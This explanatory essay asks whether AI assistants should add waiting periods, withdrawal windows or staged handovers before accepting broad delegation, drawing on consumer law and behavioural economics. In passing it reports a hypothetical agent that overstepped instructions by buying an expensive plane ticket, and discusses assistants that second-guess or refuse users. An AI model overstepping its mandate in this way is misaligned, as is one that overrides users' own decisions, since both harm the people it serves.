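# Cooling-off periods and deliberate friction before AI assistants accept broad delegation

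## What does it mean to slow down a request for broad delegation?

A cooling-off period is a set time for reconsidering a decision, either before it takes effect or afterwards. Buyers in the European Union, for example, generally have fourteen days to cancel an online purchase and get a refund, and US federal rules give buyers three business days to cancel many doorstep sales. Some places also make gun buyers or surgical patients wait before going ahead.

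Many AI assistants can now send email, make payments and agree to terms for their users, and some accept standing permission to do so. Because they take requests in ordinary language, a user can hand over a large part of her affairs in one sentence, and it is not obvious that the assistant should accept immediately.

There appears to be no direct trial of a wait before broad delegation to an AI assistant, so most of the evidence has to come from neighbouring fields, such as consumer law, waiting periods for guns and surgery, and experiments on friction in AI tools. Friction means any time, effort or extra step between wanting something and getting it. It can prevent mistakes, but it can also obstruct people who know what they want. Friction that no benefit justifies is usually called sludge.

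In a hypothetical case, Dana, who is self-employed, discovers that she has missed a tax deadline. At 11:40 that night, she tells her assistant to take over her email, bank accounts and client contracts, and to stop asking her about them. She means it, and nobody has tricked her. The request is legal and clear enough to act on.

### How much it covers, and how hard it is to undo

Broad delegation means giving an assistant standing authority over a whole area of one's affairs rather than a single task.

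One feature of broad delegation is the range of acts it covers. "Pay this invoice" covers one act. "Pay any invoice under £200" covers a class of acts that Dana can picture in advance. "Handle my money" covers acts she has never thought about. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind framework for passing work to AI agents, similarly separates "atomic execution", where the agent keeps to a strict specification of a narrow task, from "open-ended delegation", where it may break an objective down and pursue sub-goals. It also says that delegation transfers authority and responsibility along with the task, so Dana is changing who makes the decisions as well as who does the work.

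The other dimension is reversibility, which Tomašev and colleagues define as the degree to which the effects of a task can be undone. Drafting an email is reversible, but sending one to an outsider, executing a trade or deleting a database is not. A task's coverage does not determine its reversibility. An assistant that tags ten thousand family photographs has wide coverage but does little that its owner cannot reverse, while selling a house is a single act that is very hard to undo. A delay is most worth considering when a request has wide coverage and includes much that the user could not reverse, as Dana's does.

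She can presumably revoke the assistant's access on Wednesday morning, but that only prevents further actions. If the assistant signed a contract with a client overnight, the client can still hold her to it, and if it sent a curt message to her best customer, the customer has already read it.

Delegation can also erode skills, though more slowly. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people who stop doing routine work may lose the ability to do it, or to judge whether somebody else is doing it well. They base this on older experience with automation and do not measure it for AI assistants. Some lost skills don't matter. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) does not count a person as disempowered if they can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS. If Dana forgets how to format an invoice, she has lost very little. But if after two years she no longer knows which clients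 pay late or what rates she has agreed to, she won't be in a position to take the work back, even though she can switch the assistant off.

### The grant and the later approvals

Granting an assistant authority is different from approving each of its later actions, as when it shows the user a draft and asks whether to send it. Tomašev and colleagues want safeguards at both points. They want a consent screen that sets out the agent's reputation, autonomy, capabilities and permissions when the user grants authority, and then an explicit confirmation before any action that is irreversible or has serious consequences.

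People who receive too many approval requests are known to start clicking through them. In Dana's case the problem is simpler because she has told the assistant to stop asking. This waives every later approval in advance, so the grant, which she makes once, late at night, is the only decision she is sure to make.

Tomašev and colleagues would probably not let an assistant accept Dana's request as it stands. They reserve standing permissions for routine, low-stakes tasks that are easy to reverse. When the stakes are high, they want the agent to have access only when a task needs it and only until the task ends, with human approval where appropriate. On a plain reading, sorting Dana's inbox could qualify for standing permission, but signing her contracts could not. The rule is defensible, but it limits what anyone can delegate, including people who have thought hard about it. Slowing the grant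 down is milder, because the user can still have everything she asked for.

### Four devices on one timeline

A handover of authority has four moments: the request, the grant, when the authority takes effect, and the first action that nobody can undo. Without friction, the first three happen within the same second, and the fourth may follow within minutes. There are four ways to add time between them.

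One way to slow down a request is to require more effort from the user before the assistant accepts. The assistant might require Dana to write out limits, such as the largest payment it may make, the clients it may not write to, and the contracts it may renew. This takes her perhaps twenty minutes, but the delay matters less than turning a vague grant into a specific one. While writing the limits, Dana may realize that she doesn't know what she wants done about a particular client. Having to tick a box also adds effort, but it wouldn't help her discover this.

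With a waiting period, the assistant does not act on Dana's grant of authority until a set time has passed. If she must then confirm the grant, nothing is handed over if she has lost interest. If the grant takes effect automatically, her silence counts as consent, and the wait protects her only if she remembers to object.

A withdrawal window opens once the authority has taken effect, and while it lasts Dana can cancel without giving a reason. She could revoke access anyway, but the window lets her do so on favourable terms. Tomašev and colleagues say that users should be able to withdraw consent at any time, subject to the terms of the agreement or to exit penalties, and a withdrawal window would remove those conditions. Cancelling cannot recall what the assistant has already sent, such as a signature that a client is relying on. A designer could bar the assistant from irreversible actions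 while the window is open, but for those actions the window would then be a waiting period.

A staged handover gives the assistant authority in steps, each wider than the last, and Dana decides whether to allow each new step. If the steps widen automatically on a schedule, she has only a slow version of granting everything at once. Done properly, staging also gives her evidence about how the assistant handles her clients. A week of waiting would leave her calmer but no better informed, whereas a week in which the assistant drafted her replies would show her how it does the work.

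Suppose a client emails a contract renewal that same evening, at a lower rate, and wants an answer by Friday. The table shows what happens to the renewal over a week under each arrangement.

| Device | Tuesday night | Wednesday morning | The following Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Authority takes effect | The assistant signs the renewal | Dana can revoke access, but the renewal stands |
| Added effort | Dana writes out limits, then makes the grant | The assistant signs only if her limits allow it | The same limits apply |
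| Waiting period of one week | Dana makes the grant, and nothing takes effect | The renewal sits in her inbox for her to answer | Authority takes effect if she confirms |
| Withdrawal window of one week | Authority takes effect | The assistant signs the renewal | Her last day to cancel without a reason, but the renewal stands |
| Staged handover | The assistant may read and sort email | It drafts a reply, and Dana decides whether to send it | Dana decides whether it may send routine email |

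The waiting period looks safest in this table partly because of the example used. If the lower rate was the best Dana could hope for and she was too swamped to answer by Friday, the wait has lost her a client. Either way, it has delayed her already late tax return by another week.

### What she asks for and what she would ask for later

Dana's stated intent is what she asks for now, and her reflective intent is what she would ask for after informed, unhurried thought. If she would still want the whole handover after a good night's sleep and a look at what the assistant can do, she is a settled user, and any delay inconveniences her. If she would not, her grant is a mistaken handover. The request she types at twenty to midnight is the same in either case.

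Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, which sets out how the company wants its assistant Claude to behave, draws a similar distinction between a user's immediate desires and the final goals behind them. It treats reliance on the assistant as acceptable when the person would endorse it on reflection. It also tells Claude to respect people's right to make decisions within their own lives, and not to assume too much about what a user "really" wants.

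These instructions conflict in a case like Dana's. Nobody can observe reflective intent at the moment of the request. An assistant that guessed at it and refused her would be substituting its judgement for hers, which Sharma and colleagues regard as disempowering even when the motive is good. The four devices are appealing because they avoid the guess. They give Dana time, make her think, or show her some results, and then let her decide. Whether people use the time to reflect is an empirical question.

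### How obedience can cost control

An assistant can do exactly what its user says and still leave her with less control. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) made an early case for this in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*. They argue that alignment with human intent is not enough for safety, because people's intentions are partly a product of their dealings with AI systems. In their simulations, people's options narrow even though the systems are truthful and do not coerce anyone. Their preferred remedy is to make preserving human agency a goal that the system must weigh separately from satisfying requests. They also claim that systems faithful to intent converge on removing human control. Simple simulations are weak support for such a broad claim, and the paper is concerned with superhuman systems rather than assistants that answer a freelancer's email. Dana's case needs only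 the weaker point that a faithful assistant will reduce her control because she asked it to.

Sharma and colleagues had language models classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, looking among other things for users who outsourced value-laden decisions and actions. About one in 5,500 conversations (0.018%) showed signs that the user had gone on to act against their own values. In one cluster of about fifty cases, people had sent partners, relatives and exes messages that the assistant had drafted or coached. Many regretted it immediately, saying things like "it wasn't me".

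This is rare, though the true rate is probably higher, since the method catches regret only when the user comes back to the same conversation and expresses it. The study also covers chats, not standing authority. These people read each message and sent it themselves, which is more checking than Dana proposes to do. Perhaps more useful for her case, conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received thumbs-up ratings at an above-average rate in a separate set of user feedback. A user's approval at the time is therefore weak evidence of what she will think later. Sharma and colleagues allow that the ratings may instead reflect a robust wish to defer among many people, and they do not treat deference as harmful in itself.

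The worry also applies to whole societies. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, states and cultures serve human interests reasonably well because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because they need human labour and thought to run. As AI replaces that labour and thought, both forms of influence weaken. AI systems may also pursue these institutions' existing bad incentives more effectively than people did. Trouble in one system then spreads to others, as when economic power buys political influence, until humans can no longer command resources or affect outcomes. Kulveit and colleagues hold that this can happen without any AI rebelling, even while every system successfully follows its local goals, so aligning each one with its user is not sufficient. The argument is contested, and *Why do we need social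 singularity?* (2026) criticises the mechanisms of this scenario and a related one. Even if the argument is right, a week's wait for Dana would do little to stop the drift, because competition drives it by displacing the firms and states that hold back.

The four devices are also not designed for a more familiar problem, an agent that departs from its instructions. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI paper, describes a hypothetical assistant whose user wants supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The assistant buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late for a refund. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, addresses misread instructions and execution errors, such as a wrong medication dosage, with remedies that include clarifying questions and tighter control of side effects. A waiting period would not have helped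 the cheesecake user, who would have confirmed the same request a week later. Dana's assistant, by contrast, understands her correctly and does as it is told, so her own choice is what needs a second look. As a side benefit, a staged handover might still limit the damage from a faulty agent, since it restricts what the agent can access in the early weeks.

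## Why might someone regret a handover they sincerely asked for?

By Friday, Dana may regret sending that message, even though she meant it. Perhaps she was panicking and has since calmed down, or she cared too much about getting rid of the work that night. Someone may have pressured her, or she may not have known something about the assistant. These explanations can overlap, but they need different remedies, and a delay that helps with one can be useless for another.

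### A mood that passes

People often knowingly act against their own interests. *Out of Control* (Loewenstein, 1996) attributes this to "visceral factors" such as hunger, pain, craving, fear and anger. These are usually unpleasant, and they also change how much a person wants other things. As they get stronger, they crowd out nearly every goal except making the feeling stop.

The effect is selective. A hungry person becomes impatient about food, but would probably make the same choices about money as anybody else. Dana could therefore be rash about anything that might relieve the pressure from the tax office and level-headed about everything else, so an assistant could not infer much from how calm she sounds in the rest of the conversation. Loewenstein adds that strong feelings turn people's attention inward. At 11:40 at night, Dana is unlikely to think much about how her clients will feel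 about hearing from software.

Such feelings change faster than tastes do, which is a good reason to make her wait. But she has to confirm the handover when the wait ends, or the assistant will still be acting on a decision she made in a panic. The hour matters too, because if the assistant asks her to confirm at 11:40 the following Tuesday, after another awful day, she may be in the same state the wait was meant to get her out of.

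### Wanting relief now

Present bias is the tendency to give extra weight to whatever happens immediately. It applies on any date, so Dana will have it next Tuesday as strongly as she does tonight.

Economists often represent present bias with the beta-delta model, which David Laibson used in a 1997 paper. As Imas, Kuhn and Mironova (2016) describe it in *Waiting to Choose*, an immediate cost or benefit gets its full weight, and one that arrives t periods later gets a weight of β × δ^t. Delta is ordinary discounting, which reduces the weight steadily as the delay grows. Beta, when it is below 1, further reduces the weight of everything that isn't immediate by the same proportion.

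Suppose Dana's beta is 0.6 and her delta is 1, so she discounts the future only through beta. Delegating gives her relief worth 10 as soon as it takes effect and a loss of 14 some time later, when, say, she has to win back a client. Since 14 is more than 10, she would do better to decline. The table shows what she does, depending on when she has to decide.

| When she decides, and when the authority starts | Weight of the relief | Weight of the cost | Total | Her answer |
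|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tonight, starting tonight | 10 | 0.6 × 14 = 8.4 | 1.6 | Accepts |
| Tonight, starting next week | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | 0.6 × 14 = 8.4 | −2.4 | Declines |
| Next week, starting at once | 10 | 0.6 × 14 = 8.4 | 1.6 | Accepts |

If a week-long waiting period ends by asking the user to confirm the handover, she faces the same temptation as before, so she gives the same answer.

A withdrawal window doesn't necessarily help either. Cancelling while it is open would save her a later cost that she weighs at 8.4, but she would give up any relief still to come. If that relief is immediate and worth more than 8.4, she keeps the arrangement. She would cancel once most of the relief was behind her, if the window was still open and the cost still avoidable. The cost may no longer be avoidable if the assistant has been signing contracts in the meantime. This could be one of several reasons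 few consumers use their rights to cancel.

Deciding in advance does work in this model. If authority always starts a week after it is granted, Dana is choosing for next week whenever she considers a handover, and she decides against it. The rule can't have exceptions, because if the assistant also accepts same-day requests, she will make one.

So present bias calls for a decision in advance, and a passing emotion calls for a confirmation at the end, but each remedy can undermine the other. One compromise is to ask Dana to confirm a day or two before the authority starts, when the panic should have gone but the relief would not yet be immediate. The gap might not need to be long. Imas and colleagues cite an experiment by McClure and colleagues in which present bias was no longer detectable once every reward was delayed by ten minutes. But laboratory rewards are very different from a freelancer's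 contracts, and this compromise is only a deduction from the model.

A beta of 0.6 is also rather extreme. Imas and colleagues estimated it at 0.91 from people's choices about when to do a tedious task, close to an earlier estimate of 0.90. At 0.91, Dana would weigh the later cost at nearly 13 and decline even at 11:40 at night. She would accept by mistake only if the cost were between 10 and about 11, and the mistake would be small. My example would therefore overstate the problem for an average participant in those studies, though somebody who has just missed a tax deadline may not be average.

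### Pressure, and things she didn't know

High-pressure salespeople tell buyers that the house will go to someone else by tomorrow, or that the discount on the stereo is for today only. Loewenstein presumes that they, like con artists, insist on immediate action because they know that feelings subside. He also describes lawyers who save the damaging questions in a deposition until the witness is tired and will concede things just to get it over with.

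Dana was under no such pressure, but suppose the company behind her assistant had offered her a year at half price if she granted full access before midnight. A compulsory wait would make that deadline pointless. It would help less against a business partner who has been telling her for months to get organised, or an assistant that sends her daily reminders of how many hours she could be saving, because either could keep up the pressure for another week. A delay protects against persuasion mainly if the persuasion stops during it. She should also be able to say no easily, without explaining herself to whoever was persuading her.

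Waiting alone helps least when someone is missing information. Dana may not know that the assistant will accept a lower rate to get a renewal signed. A week's wait won't tell her that, though it may make her more confident because she has "slept on it". She needs a plain account of what the assistant would do with her contracts, or a staged handover in which she sees its drafts.

### What people do when they have to wait

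Under the beta-delta model, making people wait before they choose should change nothing unless they can bind themselves in the meantime. Imas and colleagues tested this on 122 people from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Participants had to divide a task between two one-hour periods. The task was to count the zeros in large tables of zeros and ones, which took about a minute per table. Delaying the work usually increased the total. In one choice, for example, participants could do 40 tables in the first hour, 60 in the second, or some mixture, though in another the total was 40 either way.

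Some participants chose as soon as they saw the options. Others saw the same options, waited an hour before choosing, and then started the first work period immediately. Those who waited assigned an average of 35.4 tables to the first hour of work, compared with 30.4 for those who chose straight away. The share of choices that put all the work first was also higher, at 73% compared with 46%. When putting work off carried no penalty, the difference was smaller and not statistically significant. This is some evidence that waiting made people better at spotting the option that avoided the penalty, and not just keener to start.

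A third group chose an hour in advance, the arrangement favoured under the beta-delta model. Their choices shifted in the same direction, but only about a quarter as far by the pooled averages (the paper's introduction gives 40%). The remaining participants waited an hour before seeing the options and chose much like the people who had not waited.

The result for that last group matters for any design. If the assistant makes Dana wait a week before showing her what she would be handing over, the week is probably wasted. She needs the details at the start so that she can think about them while she waits.

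Imas and colleagues then repeated the comparison with 72 people in a laboratory, where nobody could use a phone or ask a friend. Those who waited assigned 14% more tables to the first hour than those who did not, compared with 17% more online. They did no better on trick questions they had not seen before the wait, so they had apparently thought harder about the choice they knew was coming without becoming more reflective in general.

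In a field study, 258 customers of a small grocery in Bukavu, in the Democratic Republic of Congo, each received a coupon for one bag of flour, which gained another bag for every day the customer kept it, up to five. When customers could redeem the coupon on the spot, 25% took the single bag, compared with 9% when the whole schedule started a day later. Imas and colleagues regard this as weaker evidence than the other two studies, because customers already in the shop save a trip by redeeming immediately and may also doubt that the extra flour will be there tomorrow.

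These results count against the pessimistic bottom row of Dana's table, because people changed their choices at a point when the model predicts they wouldn't. Imas and colleagues prefer the explanation that future consequences are hard to picture, and that people picture them better after going over them a few times. Their estimates suggest that having no time to deliberate distorted choices more than present bias did. If so, confirming at the end may help more than the arithmetic implies.

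I would not rely heavily on this evidence. The stakes were an hour of counting or a few bags of flour, and the patient choice was plainly better in terms of work or food. Dana's choice has no obvious answer. Imas and colleagues also say they don't know how long a wait needs to be, or whether it stops working when people face it repeatedly.

Bargaining experiments bear more directly on emotion, and their results are harder to reconcile. They use the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, neither player gets anything. People often reject low offers even though it costs them money, and this is usually attributed to anger or a sense of fairness.

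In *Let me sleep on it*, Grimm and Mengel (2010) had 168 students in Maastricht play an ultimatum game for 10 euros. Half the responders answered their offer immediately, and the other half first spent about ten minutes on a questionnaire. Acceptance of 1-euro offers rose from 0% without the delay to 66% with it, and acceptance of 2-euro offers rose from 16% to 75%. The kind of questionnaire made no detectable difference. These effects are very large for a ten-minute delay, but each group had only 42 responders and only some of them received low offers, so the percentages are based on very few people.

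Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz (2008), in *Cooling-Off in Negotiations*, ran a much larger version online with 1,250 participants. Responders made a decision and then unexpectedly learned that they could revise it 24 hours later. Some played for cash and others for tickets in a lottery with prizes of 500 euros, a cheap way to make the stakes feel high. Rejections fell from 27.7% to 20.5% among responders offered two of ten tickets, but only from 42.6% to 39.4% among those offered 2 of 10 euros.

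Even the lottery result is fragile. Eleven people switched to accepting and three switched the other way, which gives a p-value of 0.029 on a one-sided test. On a two-sided test, the p-value would be just above the usual 5% threshold.

Ten minutes had a much larger effect in Maastricht than a whole day did online, possibly because the Maastricht students had not yet answered when the delay began. The online participants had already said no and would have had to reverse themselves, which people tend to dislike. Oechssler and colleagues acknowledge that this could have hidden part of the effect. There was also less room for acceptance to rise online, where 57% accepted 2 euros immediately, compared with only 16% in Maastricht. After the delay, the two groups were closer, at 61% online and 75% in Maastricht.

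Other studies do not settle the question. Bieleke, Gollwitzer and colleagues (2017) cite another experiment in which an enforced pause made people more likely to accept unfair offers, and one in which time pressure made them less likely to. But Imas and colleagues cite work by Andersen and colleagues in which time to reflect had no effect in games about sharing and cheating.

If the first of those explanations is right, the usual kind of waiting period would probably be less useful, because it starts after Dana has made her request. It might be better for the assistant to treat her message as an enquiry, show her the terms, and ask for her first real decision the next day. Nobody appears to have tested this with delegation.

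The online study also gives some reason to doubt that a night's sleep removes the feeling. At their final decision, people with an unfair offer still reported more anger and envy than people with an even split. Of the eleven lottery players who changed their minds and accepted, nine explained, in one way or another, that two tickets are better than none. They seem to have been paying more attention to what they could win. It is hard to say whether their own anger had faded.

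### Does Dana know better on Wednesday?

All of this assumes that the later decision is the one to trust, but results from the ultimatum game give reason to doubt that. Responders who waited accepted more offers and so earned more money, but they also became more willing to put up with being treated badly. Grimm and Mengel ask which of the two decisions reveals what people really prefer, and do not claim to know. Similarly, someone who indignantly refuses an assistant's one-sided terms might accept them a day later.

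Schelling (1978), in *Egonomics, or the Art of Self-Management*, treated self-control as a problem of managing competing selves. His *The Intimate Contest for Self-Command* (1980) suggests that a single brain should be able to represent more than one "person", and that a change in the body's chemistry can briefly turn us into somebody else. An outsider who wants to help must then decide which self to help, and the later one is not always the right choice. Loewenstein borrows Schelling's example of a person who puts the alarm clock across the room so that she will have to get up. Most of us would side with her earlier self, who made a plan, over her later self, who wants to stay in bed.

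Michael Schrage, a lecturer at MIT's business school, applies Schelling's idea to AI agents in a white paper summarised by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy. His example is a finance chief preparing for an earnings call. Earlier in the day she wants to test her assumptions and keep her options open. By midnight she is exhausted, has seventeen decisions outstanding, and tells her agent to clear the queue. The agent does so, siding by default with whichever self is typing. Schrage thinks this default should be a deliberate choice. He proposes a charter that says which of a person's interests the agent may represent, and a "reflective escrow" that holds a proposed decision and the reasons for it before it takes effect.

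This diagnosis fits Dana very well. The remedy is harder, because whoever writes the charter will be in one mood or another at the time. Schrage also denies that the contest is always between a wise long-term self and a foolish short-term one. Speed and deliberation can both be legitimate aims, as can generosity and discipline. His argument is theoretical, and he offers no test of whether an escrow leads to better decisions.

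A waiting period is easier to justify when the person has asked for it. *Exploring a Behavioral Model of “Positive Friction” in Human-AI Interaction* (Chen and Schmidt, 2024) includes waiting periods among the devices that can save people from themselves, but it is referring to people with clear goals and a concrete wish to change, like the owner of the alarm clock. If Dana had told her assistant in March never to accept a big request from her after ten at night, it could justifiably hold her to that in April, but she gave no such instruction. A wait she didn't choose needs another justification, and the assistant may be wrong to assume that she will be grateful for it later.

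It may be false because a tired person can be right about being overloaded. Visceral factors carry information. Loewenstein says that it makes sense to eat when hungry, and that a slightly sleepy person who leaves work early isn't being self-destructive. He thinks the trouble comes when these feelings are more intense, and it isn't obvious from the outside how tired Dana is. She has missed a tax deadline, which is decent evidence that she has too much to do.

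Dana may also make the wrong decision once she is calm. Loewenstein's theory also holds that people underweigh feelings they had in the past or will have in the future. On Wednesday morning, Dana may find it hard to recall how bad Tuesday night was. She could cancel the handover, feel sensible, and miss another deadline in the autumn. If the assistant kept a note of her reasons from Tuesday and showed it to her when asking her to confirm, she could at least weigh them against her view on Wednesday. Schrage's escrow could do something similar, since it stores the reasoning alongside the decision.

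Someone who is overloaded can still ask for the wrong kind of help. Being swamped is a reason to get help tonight with a tax return and unread email. It is a much weaker reason to let an assistant sign contracts, and hardly any reason to tell the assistant never to ask about them.

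## Do rights to cancel afterwards protect people?

Suppose the assistant accepts Dana's request immediately and gives her two weeks to cancel. Of the four devices, this one probably inconveniences her least, because she still gets help tonight. Consumer law has relied on cancellation periods since the 1960s.

### What the laws were for

Britain introduced a right to cancel in the Hire-Purchase Act 1964. Under hire purchase, a buyer takes the goods home and pays in instalments, so one conversation can leave a household with a long debt. The right to cancel was the idea of the Molony Committee, a government committee on consumer protection. *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* (Sovern, 2014) recounts that the committee's members wanted buyers to have time to understand the bargain and weigh it against their needs and means. But they found it "novel and not inherently attractive" that responsible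 adults should not be free to bind themselves on the spot. They also suspected that a salesman willing to deceive a customer would also deceive the finance company about what had happened and in what order.

In the United States, the Truth in Lending Act 1968 gives borrowers three business days to cancel many loans secured on their homes, though not the mortgage they use to buy one. The House of Representatives had originally passed a version that made lenders disclose the terms at least three days before the deal. Negotiators from the two chambers replaced this with a right to cancel for three days afterwards, and Sovern notes that they gave no reason in their report. The experiments by Imas and colleagues slightly support the House's version, since people chose better when they saw the options first and then waited.

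The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer law, applied the same three-day period to doorstep sales in a rule that took effect in 1974. Witnesses at its hearings described salesmen who stayed until the customer gave in. A shopper can leave a shop, but one witness pointed out that a householder who left by the back door would still have a salesman in the living room. People at home also couldn't compare prices. The three days were supposed to give buyers time away from the salesman's pressure and a chance to look elsewhere.

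European law once gave doorstep buyers at least seven days to cancel. According to the Max Planck Encyclopedia of European Private Law's *Doorstep Selling*, this was to give them a fair chance to decide freely and reasonably. The period is now fourteen days and also covers distance sales, which include most online shopping. Since 19 June 2026, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2673* (2023) has also required traders who sell online to offer an online withdrawal function. This is meant to make withdrawing as effortless as buying, according to the European Consumer Centre Finland's *Requirement for online stores to offer a statutory withdrawal function in June*. The law firm Loyens & Loeff describes a button labelled "withdraw from contract here", or something equally clear, that must stay available for the whole withdrawal period. The buyer identifies the contract and then submits the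 withdrawal.

If Dana were an EU consumer who had just subscribed to her assistant online, she could presumably use this button to cancel. The button might not help if she had subscribed a year ago and was only now giving the assistant access to her bank accounts, because widening an assistant's access isn't necessarily a new purchase.

### How often do people cancel?

Sovern, a law professor, surveyed American businesses in 2010. His research assistants called 1,875 firms that they believed had to offer a right to cancel, and 200 (10.7%) agreed to answer. Of these, 175 were home improvement contractors and 25 were gyms. About 155 said they gave customers written notice of the right, and only these firms answered the remaining questions. Together they had given out at least 162,546 notices.

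Of these firms, 35% said no buyer had ever cancelled within the three days, and another 29% said fewer than 1% did. Only 3% reported a rate of 10% or more. For comparison, Sovern cites an estimate that shoppers returned 8.77% of American retail sales in 2012, though that figure includes unwanted gifts and fraud.

Some sellers also told buyers about the right in person. Their answers differed from those of sellers who left it to the paperwork:

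| Share of sellers reporting that | Written notice only (51 sellers) | Written notice and told in person (106 sellers) |
|---|---|---|
| No buyer had ever cancelled | 53% | 27% |
| Either none or fewer than 1% had cancelled | 80% | 57% |
| At least 1% had cancelled | 20% | 43% |

The table gives percentages of sellers, not buyers, so it doesn't show that telling buyers doubles the number who cancel. The bottom row is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Sovern counted answers such as "very few" as between 1% and 5%. All eleven sellers who gave such answers were in the group that told buyers. If "very few" meant less than 1%, the gap in that row would shrink to about 33% against 20%. This choice doesn't affect the top row.

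A larger problem is that sellers chose for themselves whether to mention the right to cancel. Those who explained it to every customer may differ in other ways from those who hoped customers wouldn't notice it. One seller admitted avoiding the subject because raising it might give a customer the idea of cancelling. A firm with thirty customers is also more likely to have had no cancellations than a firm with three thousand.

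Sovern acknowledges other limits. The firms that agreed to answer questions unpaid may be more scrupulous than others, and so give their customers less reason to cancel. Firms may also have misremembered cancellations or preferred not to admit them. True doorstep sellers, the original target of these laws, had become too rare to survey.

Earlier research also found that few people used their right to cancel. In a survey of more than 1,400 consumers conducted for the FTC in 1981, many had recently bought something covered by its cooling-off rule, but none had used the rule to cancel. In a second survey that year, company executives estimated that customers cancelled 0.3% of direct sales contracts within three days.

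People seem to use cooling-off rights somewhat more in Australia. Consumer Affairs Victoria's *Cooling-off periods in Victoria* (2009) estimates, from telephone interviews with 1,500 people, that about 8% of the state's consumers had used one in the previous two years. This figure counts people rather than contracts and covers purchases ranging from cars to houses, so it does not contradict the American figures.

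The rights have at least cost sellers little. When Congress was considering them, an Amway lawyer predicted the "total destruction" of direct selling. In 1981, about half the executives asked reported some cost, mostly for things like printing, extra staff and lost commissions. When the FTC invited comments on its rule in 2009, only one merchant objected. He sold fresh fish and worried that it would spoil before he could get it back. In 2010, 83% of the sellers who answered Sovern's question about cost said the right had cost them nothing or very little.

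But a right to cancel costs sellers little when almost nobody uses it. Their costs would rise if more buyers cancelled, so these figures can't show that a widely used right would be just as cheap.

### Why so few people use the right

Many people probably don't know about the right to cancel. Few read contracts, and the difference between the two groups of sellers is what one would expect if some buyers learn of the right only when somebody mentions it. But ignorance can't be the only reason people don't cancel, because in the 1981 consumer survey, 80% of the buyers concerned said they knew before agreeing that they could cancel, and none of them did.

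Timing explains some of this. About four in five of those buyers received their goods after the three days had passed, too late to cancel if they found fault with them. Only seven people reported being unhappy before anything arrived. Consumer Affairs Victoria concludes that these rights do little good when problems emerge long afterwards. It also found that people rarely use them for retirement villages and building work, where negotiations take so long that anyone with doubts pulls out before signing. Dana's handover has no such lead-up, which favours giving her a window to cancel. But if the assistant mishandles a contract renewal due in four months, a two-week window will have closed by then.

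Others know about the right in time but feel bound anyway. People tend to value things more once they own them, and to play down evidence that they chose badly. Politeness also stops some people. Of the dissatisfied buyers in the 1981 survey who did nothing, 27% said they hadn't wanted to offend the salesperson, although the group was very small and most of them said they weren't that dissatisfied. Present bias can also keep people from cancelling.

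In an Australian experiment, Paul Harrison and Josh Newton of Deakin University tried to separate the decision from the effort of acting on it. They gave 759 people an initial choice in an online survey and then different ways of changing it. Consumer Action Law Centre's *New research shows cooling off doesn’t work* (2016) reports that nobody changed their choice in the group that had to get in touch to cancel, or in the group that had to get in touch to opt in. In a third group, where the researchers contacted people and asked them, 30% switched.

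So a sizeable minority preferred the alternative but would not bother to ask for it. The Centre, which commissioned the study, campaigns for stronger consumer protection, and these are headline results from a survey rather than from real purchases. A rate of exactly zero in two groups seems unlikely in ordinary life. Even so, the result suggests that keeping an arrangement without comment is weak evidence of being happy with it.

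### Could an unused right still be working?

Buyers might rarely use the right to cancel because it has made sellers behave better, leaving few sales to cancel. Senator Frank Moss told the FTC's hearings that high-pressure selling would become pointless if a sale still had to make sense to the buyer after reflection. Some state officials reported a sharp fall in complaints after their states passed such laws.

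Sovern finds it implausible that a right to cancel deters unscrupulous sellers, because they are unlikely to fear something that rarely happens. But rare use doesn't rule out deterrence, since a successful deterrent would rarely be needed. The strength of the threat depends on whether badly treated buyers would cancel. Michigan already had a cancellation law when its consumer council received 68 complaints about doorstep sales in a year, and in only seven of those cases had the buyer asked the seller to cancel within three business days. If so few buyers used the right, even among those annoyed enough to complain to a public body, it can't have been much of a threat.

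The 1981 survey came closest to a direct comparison. In states that let people cancel telephone purchases, 76.6% of buyers were "very satisfied", compared with 69.6% in states that did not. Deterrence would predict a difference in this direction, but the samples were small. People in states without the right were slightly more likely to believe they had it than people in states with it.

Recent Australian evidence is less encouraging. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) reviewed unsolicited selling, where buyers already have ten business days to cancel. The ACCC's *Misleading and high pressure unsolicited sales practices widespread* reports that two-thirds of the people surveyed said they had felt pressured, and about 40% of recent buyers had regretted a purchase. Buyers also said that only 63% of salespeople had told them about the right to cancel. That right has not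 stopped the behaviour it was meant to discourage, though selling might have been worse without it.

Deterrence would matter even less in Dana's case, because nobody talked her into anything. It could matter if the company behind her assistant were pushing customers to grant full access and lost something, such as that month's fee, when a customer cancelled. A company that loses nothing from cancellations has no reason to discourage hasty grants.

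### How a right to cancel can help the seller

Hoeppner (2012), in *The unintended consequence of doorstep consumer protection*, argues that a cooling-off period can make things worse for buyers. A seller who knows that the buyer has a week to cancel has a reason to make her commitment last longer than a week. He might open with a large request, then retreat to a smaller one, so that she feels she owes him a concession. Or he might have her fill in the sales agreement herself, because people like to stay consistent with what they have actively done. The psychologist Robert Cialdini found sales organisations using the second technique specifically in response to cooling-off laws.

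Cancelling also takes effort, and Hoeppner thinks this effort and the buyer's sense of commitment reinforce each other. He predicts that too many people will sign and too few will cancel, though he bases this on existing psychology and did not measure it himself. The new European button should weaken the predicted effect somewhat by removing most of the effort, but it doesn't reduce the sense of commitment.

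Some evidence suggests that a right to cancel makes people more willing to buy. In Sovern's survey, 31% of sellers thought so, although 58% did not. According to The New Daily's *Telemarketers are using cooling-off periods against us* (2016), Harrison's study found that telemarketers and door-knockers used the cooling-off period to push people into purchases. Dana might likewise delegate more at midnight if she reads on the screen that she can undo it all later.

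The argument also suggests a drawback to another device, which is making Dana write out her own limits before the assistant accepts. Like a customer who fills in his own sales agreement, she will have put work into the arrangement, and after twenty minutes of it she may be more reluctant to cancel the next day.

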